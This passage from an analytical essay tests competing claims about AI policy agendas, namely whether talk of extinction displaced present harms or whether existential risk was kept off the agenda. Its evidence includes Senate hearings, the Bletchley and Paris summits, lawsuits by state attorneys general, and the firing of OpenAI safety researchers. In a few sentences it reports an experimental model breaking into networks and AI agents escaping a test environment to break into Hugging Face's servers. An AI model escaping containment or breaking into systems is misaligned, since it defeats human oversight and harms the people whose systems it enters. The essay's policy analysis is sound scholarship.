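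The list of hearings complicates her conclusion. One of the six was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so the subcommittee gave a third of its hearings to the kinds of harm that critics say it neglected. It held both after taking testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Leach quotes representative statements but does not measure how long senators spent on each kind of risk, so her study does not show how much attention present harms lost, if any.

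She also counts the witnesses inconsistently, saying in one place that 21 people testified and in another that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants. Her list does show whose harms had advocates among the witnesses. At the journalism hearing, the witnesses were the heads of two media trade associations, the chief executive of Condé Nast, and a journalism professor. Publishers could send people to speak for them, which a job applicant rejected by an algorithm probably could not do.

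### Company influence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), cite Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power*, but only in a list of seven works on agenda-setting. They interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. But most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, meaning bent it to private interests at the public's expense.

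Some of the interviewees' examples fit the charge of framing. A British expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers to frame which harms count as "salient". An AI ethics researcher said that an outsized focus on text and image generation lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. In that example, one present-day use of AI draws attention from others, and existential risk plays no part. Other interviewees described companies warning that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, which would leave present harms unregulated even if nobody talked about extinction.

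Birhane, Angius and colleagues reached a similar result from news coverage in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They analyzed 100 articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. In 49 of the 100 they found arguments that served to justify industry's influence over regulation, which they sorted into 11 types. None of these types is about existential risk, and the most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

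That absence matters because Birhane and colleagues are severe critics of the industry and had no reason to leave out any story about extinction that companies were using to escape regulation. But their method might have missed it, because they looked for arguments that justify influence, and a distraction works by changing the subject. Their separate list of tactics includes "ethics washing", which covers companies that pose as guardians of safety without acting on it. The coding also required judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators had labeled exactly the same tactics in only 21 of the articles.

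Birhane and colleagues also say that the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI diluted it at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. Supporters of the charge need this kind of evidence, because it concerns the content of a rule. But Birhane and colleagues connect the dilution with industry's part in the drafting, not with concern about extinction.

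The dispute over California's SB 1047 also counts against the idea that companies want regulation aimed at future systems. The bill would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest companies, for a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, reports that large parts of it fought the bill "with all their might". Companies that wanted lawmakers to concentrate on advanced models should have found such a bill fairly attractive.

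Supporters of the charge can reply that companies like talking about advanced models only as long as the talk leads to voluntary promises. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the related argument that companies use safety techniques to influence the law. They count privacy tools and measures against bias among these techniques, so a company could also use its work on present harms to influence the law. On this view, companies aim to avoid binding rules of any kind, and other issues suffer along with present harms.

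### Experts and state prosecutors

In Europe, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 experts, including officials of the European Commission and Parliament, in two rounds in mid-2024. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term harms to society than about existential risk. Asked about dangers to democratic societies, 55 percent of the first-round respondents chose concentration of power, 46 percent disinformation and 41 percent algorithmic discrimination. The panel's top governance priority was transparency, fairness and trustworthiness, followed by safety evaluations of advanced models.

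So existential risk had not displaced present harms in these experts' thinking. But the panel was small, and the researchers had invited 203 people, so those who replied may not be typical. Experts' priorities also don't determine what officials do. The panel thought citizen participation was highly desirable but unlikely, and ranked it last when forced to choose.

In the United States, state attorneys general have sued over present harms from AI. On October 14, 2026, eight of them announced suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe the suits as coordinated but separately filed, with large identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people toward suicide (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). OpenAI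 answered that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026).

The suits came about a month after Coxon's warning and the essays by Marcus and Ball, but had been in preparation in some form for longer. Law360 reports that in August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to technology companies about children's use of social media and chatbots, and 47 wrote about deepfake pornography. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI by June 2026. Talk of extinction did not stop these officials from acting on present harms, even if it drew attention away from them.

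As a group, state attorneys general have acted on present harms and also on a danger closer to what people who fear losing control of AI have in mind. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about an experimental model that allegedly broke into several computer networks in July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

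A court's agenda is unusually open, though, because anyone with a legal claim and a lawyer can put a grievance before a judge, whereas a legislature can ignore a petition for years. When the attorneys general set up an AI task force in November 2025, North Carolina's Jeff Jackson said that Congress "hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait". The suits may therefore be a result of neglect in Congress, but Congress could have neglected those protections for many reasons, including the lobbying that Wei and colleagues describe.

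### Harms with no obvious forum

The attorneys general sue on behalf of people in their own states. Hanna and Bender also wrote about hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and about the contractors who label disturbing material so AI systems can filter it out. They described those workers as caught in a global race to the bottom in pay and conditions. Leach cites a report that companies often put data centers in Latin America because environmental rules are weaker there, despite the risk of drought.

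People with these grievances may live in a different country from the company responsible. An American state court has little reason to hear from them, and the Senate subcommittee's hearings covered journalism and elections, not their working conditions or water supply. Talk of existential risk is a poor explanation for this, because a government that thought only about present harms could still concentrate on its own voters' children and elections.

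### Applying the test

Bletchley is the strongest case for the charge under the five-part test. Identifiable people held the grievance and put it in writing. The organizers also created an identifiable barrier by choosing a focus on advanced AI and a short guest list. It is less certain that the summit failed to take up present harms, because the signatories wrote before it opened and could judge only the plans and the invitations.

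Companies stood to gain from this barrier because they were well represented at the summit and their critics were not. The signatories accused the companies of trying to shape the rules, but gave no evidence that they had influenced the guest list, which was the government's responsibility. A researcher could make the comparison by checking whether present harms got more time at the later summits in Seoul and Paris wherever existential risk got less. Without that comparison, the Bletchley case shows a plausible bias in who could speak, but not that existential risk displaced present harms.

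The charge is weaker as a claim about governments in general. Courts are now hearing the states' suits, and a Senate subcommittee has held hearings on journalism and deepfakes, so the charge fails the second requirement in both cases. Data labelers and people living near data centers have a stronger claim that nobody with authority is listening, but the barriers they face are distance, jurisdiction and a lack of representation, which would remain even if everyone stopped talking about extinction.

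## The charge that existential risk is kept off the agenda

People who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint, that existential risk is kept off the agenda. Some blame advocates of action on present harms, and others blame companies and governments that resist safety rules by appealing to economic growth or national rivalry. The difference matters because a government that resists regulation for the sake of growth will probably resist rules on present harms too.

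### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objected to the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the principle. Suppose investigating a danger takes resources worth c and would prevent a loss of L. Investigating is worthwhile if the danger's probability is greater than c/L, so if the loss is a thousand times larger, the threshold is a thousand times lower.

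His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit based on commercial aviation's record of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

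Price therefore argues that someone who wants to set extinction aside needs to be far more certain than someone who wants to examine it, just as emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. He says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain when scientists as prominent as Stuart Russell disagreed with them.

One could object that anyone could then block any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Hanna and Bender would reject those probabilities, but Price's rule would require them to be almost sure that the people giving the estimates are wrong.

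Price argues about what ought to be on the agenda, which is not evidence that anyone kept extinction off it. He says the question had recently come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and he wants regulators to deal with both kinds of risk. *Nature*'s editors can influence public attention, but they do not set any government's agenda. Supporting the charge against people who emphasize present harms would require evidence that officials dropped the subject because of criticism like theirs.

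### The Paris summit

The AI Action Summit is a better place to look for such evidence. President Emmanuel Macron hosted it in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, after the Bletchley summit and a smaller one in Seoul, where companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. The French organizers replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the name and chose five themes: public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance (Torchio 2025, *The Paris Summit*).

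Two commentaries for RUSI, a British defense institute, describe what the organizers dropped. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, 2025) reports that the program included no follow-up on the companies' promises. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) says that participants hastily arranged their own sessions in hotels around the city to discuss company frameworks and security threats. Discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

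In the summit's final statement (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories commended the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and backed observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and energy use. They did not mention extinction or the loss of human control over AI.

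Stuart Russell called the leaked draft "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude," according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio said the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks more seriously, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "greater focus and urgency." CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign.

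Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy in charge of the summit, had explained the choice beforehand. She said the organizers were "broadening the conversation" and that there was "no evidence" today of a risk that AI could escape human control. She also thought companies had already made plenty of commitments. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, told Axios she was confident important discussions about safety were taking place at the event.

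The organizers therefore knew about the issue and decided to leave it out. For the delegates, this was closer to nondecision-making, because most of them arrived after the organizers had settled the program.

It is less clear how much the United States had to do with the omission. Torchio writes that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* of London that the Americans had made leaving out all three a condition. But the published statement refers to the environment and several UN initiatives, and leaves out only existential risk. The United States then refused to sign. If American pressure had determined the text, all three subjects should have disappeared. Bouverot's own doubts better explain why only one did, although the organizers may also have conceded the point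 they cared about least.

### "Science fiction"

Banners in the summit's main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction," according to Campos and Touzet. In their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organizers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality." Bouverot made a similar appeal in her opening address, according to *AI Action Summit*, an account by the British trade association techUK. Ó hÉigeartaigh took this as a dismissal of existential risk. The press kit is vaguer, since the phrase appears in a passage about demystifying AI for the public. But Bouverot had also said there was "a bit of a science fiction moment" around the time of Bletchley, so his reading is probably right.

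Ridicule could be a barrier of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described in 1963. An official who privately fears losing control of AI might say nothing to avoid looking foolish, much as the professor in their example kept quiet to avoid looking disloyal. If the official's superiors made clear that such talk would end a career, they would be exercising power even by the strict definition. At Paris, however, the people known to have had this worry spoke up. Russell, Bengio and Amodei complained in public, and none of these accounts names an official who dropped the subject out of embarrassment. Calling the worry "science fiction" can also be a blunt way to say that the evidence for it is poor, and people who disagree can respond with evidence.

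Some people who wanted more attention to present harms were pleased with the result. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, called the declaration a "welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats and toward human rights and the future of work. Mark MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, saw an opportunity to "once and for all marginalize the so-called existential risks of AI." They wrote after the summit, and their approval does not show that such critics influenced it. The closest evidence of influence is Bouverot's remark that the global conversation had changed before Paris and that her team had not changed it. Critics of Bletchley may have helped change it, but so may governments that wanted investment.

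### Growth and national rivalry

Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Transformer accused him of turning a safety summit into a showcase for the country's technology industry, and pointed out that a former French digital minister had helped found Mistral, the leading French AI company. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety.

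Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted more attention to extreme risks, noticed that discussion of current harms was also muted. Shortly after the summit, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue companies over harms from AI. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, the withdrawal followed criticism from industry leaders and politicians, including Vance.

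This fits neither charge well. If talk of extinction had been the main obstacle to rules on present harms, those rules should have advanced once the organizers removed it. The Paris statement gave present harms more space, but the summit mostly produced observatories and voluntary projects, and Europe dropped a planned liability law. If people concerned with present harms pushed extinction aside, they gained little from it. Resistance to regulation would explain why both sides were disappointed, though it does not describe every company. Amodei ran one and complained that the summit did too little.

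President Donald Trump's speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, raises the same possibility. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation." Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) instead has "globalist regulation," which would leave room for American rules. That version fits his speech to the United Nations two months earlier. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI in that speech. Both reports of the Shenzhen speech continue the quotation with "or anything to control and stifle SI," his abbreviation for super intelligence. Taken literally, those words could cover a rule about chatbots for children as easily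 as a limit on advanced models.

With either wording, Trump was refusing in public, which differs from keeping an issue off the agenda. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the same talks China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control. California's SB 1047, the bill on advanced models that much of the industry fought, also reached the agenda. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in 2024, and its supporters lost an ordinary political fight when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

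### The dismissals at OpenAI

Anticipated reactions are harder to document than a public refusal. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believed that the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

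The three spoke out in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, so they are not examples of silence. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, the colleagues who stayed are the people to study. Dismissal is a real sanction, so an employee who dropped a concern for fear of it would nearly fit the 1963 definition of power. If OpenAI's denial is true, an employee who disbelieved it and kept quiet would be a case of what Bachrach and Baratz called misanticipated reactions.

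A researcher could count the safety concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals, or interview staff anonymously. Without such evidence, the letter shows a plausible fear but no issue that this fear kept from OpenAI's leaders. Safety was also on the company's agenda, since OpenAI itself had invited METR in.

### A message that performs badly

Campaigners may have a reason to avoid talking about extinction even if nobody threatens them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a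 petition.

The themes of jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to start with harms that people already recognize and connect them to measures, such as independent audits and testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

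A campaigner who follows this advice will talk less about extinction because they expect the public to be indifferent. Friedrich's rule applies here even though no elite is involved. This nearly reverses the displacement charge, because people who fear extinction would be using present harms to get public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as parental controls.

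The test is limited evidence of silence. It ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place may still persuade many people. Three messages is also a small sample, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The study also did not follow any campaigners to see whether they dropped the subject. The study does suggest a latent issue, since it cites polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, although AI ranks low when people compare it with other public problems.

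### African governments

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. Where governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. The governments said little about longer-term dangers, a category that Iluobe and Selvan use for more than existential risk. It includes concentrated power and technological dependence as well as advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

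The strategies all put heavy emphasis on economic development, and in six of the 13 countries attention to risk of any kind was low. Development seems to have crowded out both present harms and other risks. Crenson found a similar pattern with development and dirty air in American cities.

Governments short of money for health and electricity may have more urgent things to do. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation is incomplete because some of the harms have already arrived. They also cite research by others showing that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities, but they do not trace that influence in any African government. They note that present harms have identifiable victims who can press for action, whereas the longer-term dangers are diffuse. The documents they study show how governments present AI in public, not what ministers discuss, and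 they identify nobody in these countries who tried to raise the longer-term risks and failed.

### The issue arrives

By autumn 2026 existential risk was reaching governments. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. Xinhua reports that several industry leaders called for a coordinated slowdown and raised the possibility of losing control of the technology.

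On September 22 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the General Assembly of AI agents "going rogue" and asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Al Jazeera reported in November that he wanted countries to develop one within a year. Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence in October, according to the Washington Examiner. On November 9 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France signed the call, but the United States and China did not. Less than two years earlier, France had hosted a summit that left the organizers of safety sessions to find their own hotel rooms.

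Some of these events are better evidence than others. Resignations attract public attention, and a secretary-general's appeal does not oblige any government to act. The announcement of a task force does not show that it is studying extinction. But the signatories of the Paris Call made a decision about AI safety, however weak.

Trump's response looks like what Bachrach and Baratz predicted in 1963, that existing values would be defended openly when a suppressed issue reaches the agenda. He told the General Assembly he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution," and he has warned that international rules could hold America back in its race with China. Leach found similar beliefs in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, so these values were in place well before Trump used them against Guterres's proposal. There is less support for the prediction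 that such a defense endangers the bias. Trump conceded in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but one concession is weak evidence.

The fit is weaker than it looks, because any opponent of regulation would appeal to growth, whether or not anyone had suppressed the issue. Extinction had also been a main concern before, at Bletchley in 2023. It disappeared from the main program at Paris in 2025 and returned after AI agents had broken into another company's servers. New evidence of danger explains its return at least as well as the failure of a barrier to discussing it.

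### The five-part test

| Case | Grievance | Body that did not take it up | Barrier | Who gains and sustains it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit | Yes, stated in public | The summit, in its main program and statement | The organizers' choice of program | France sought investment; American influence is uncertain | Bletchley and Seoul |
| OpenAI after the dismissals | Yes, for the three researchers | Not shown | Possibly fear of dismissal | Possibly the company, which denies it | None |
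| Campaigners and the message test | Yes, in opinion polls | None named | Expected public indifference | Nobody in particular | None |
| African governments | Noticed by researchers | Several governments, judging by public documents | Other needs and hopes for growth | Perhaps technology companies | Not examined |

Paris comes closest to passing the test, and it supports this charge better than Bletchley supported the displacement charge. Critics could judge a finished program, and governments had shown at two earlier summits that they could discuss existential risk. But the host, the American administration and the competition for investment had all changed since Seoul, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changes mattered. Paris also supports the complaint about growth and rivalry better than the complaint about people who want attention on present harms, because nobody has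 documented their influence on the organizers.

The charge, as a claim about governments in general, fails the second requirement by November 2026. By then, heads of state were arguing in Shenzhen about control of AI, and the signatories of the Paris Call had agreed on testing and alerts. Campaigners can fairly object that governments have settled for too little, but that objection is to decisions governments have made.
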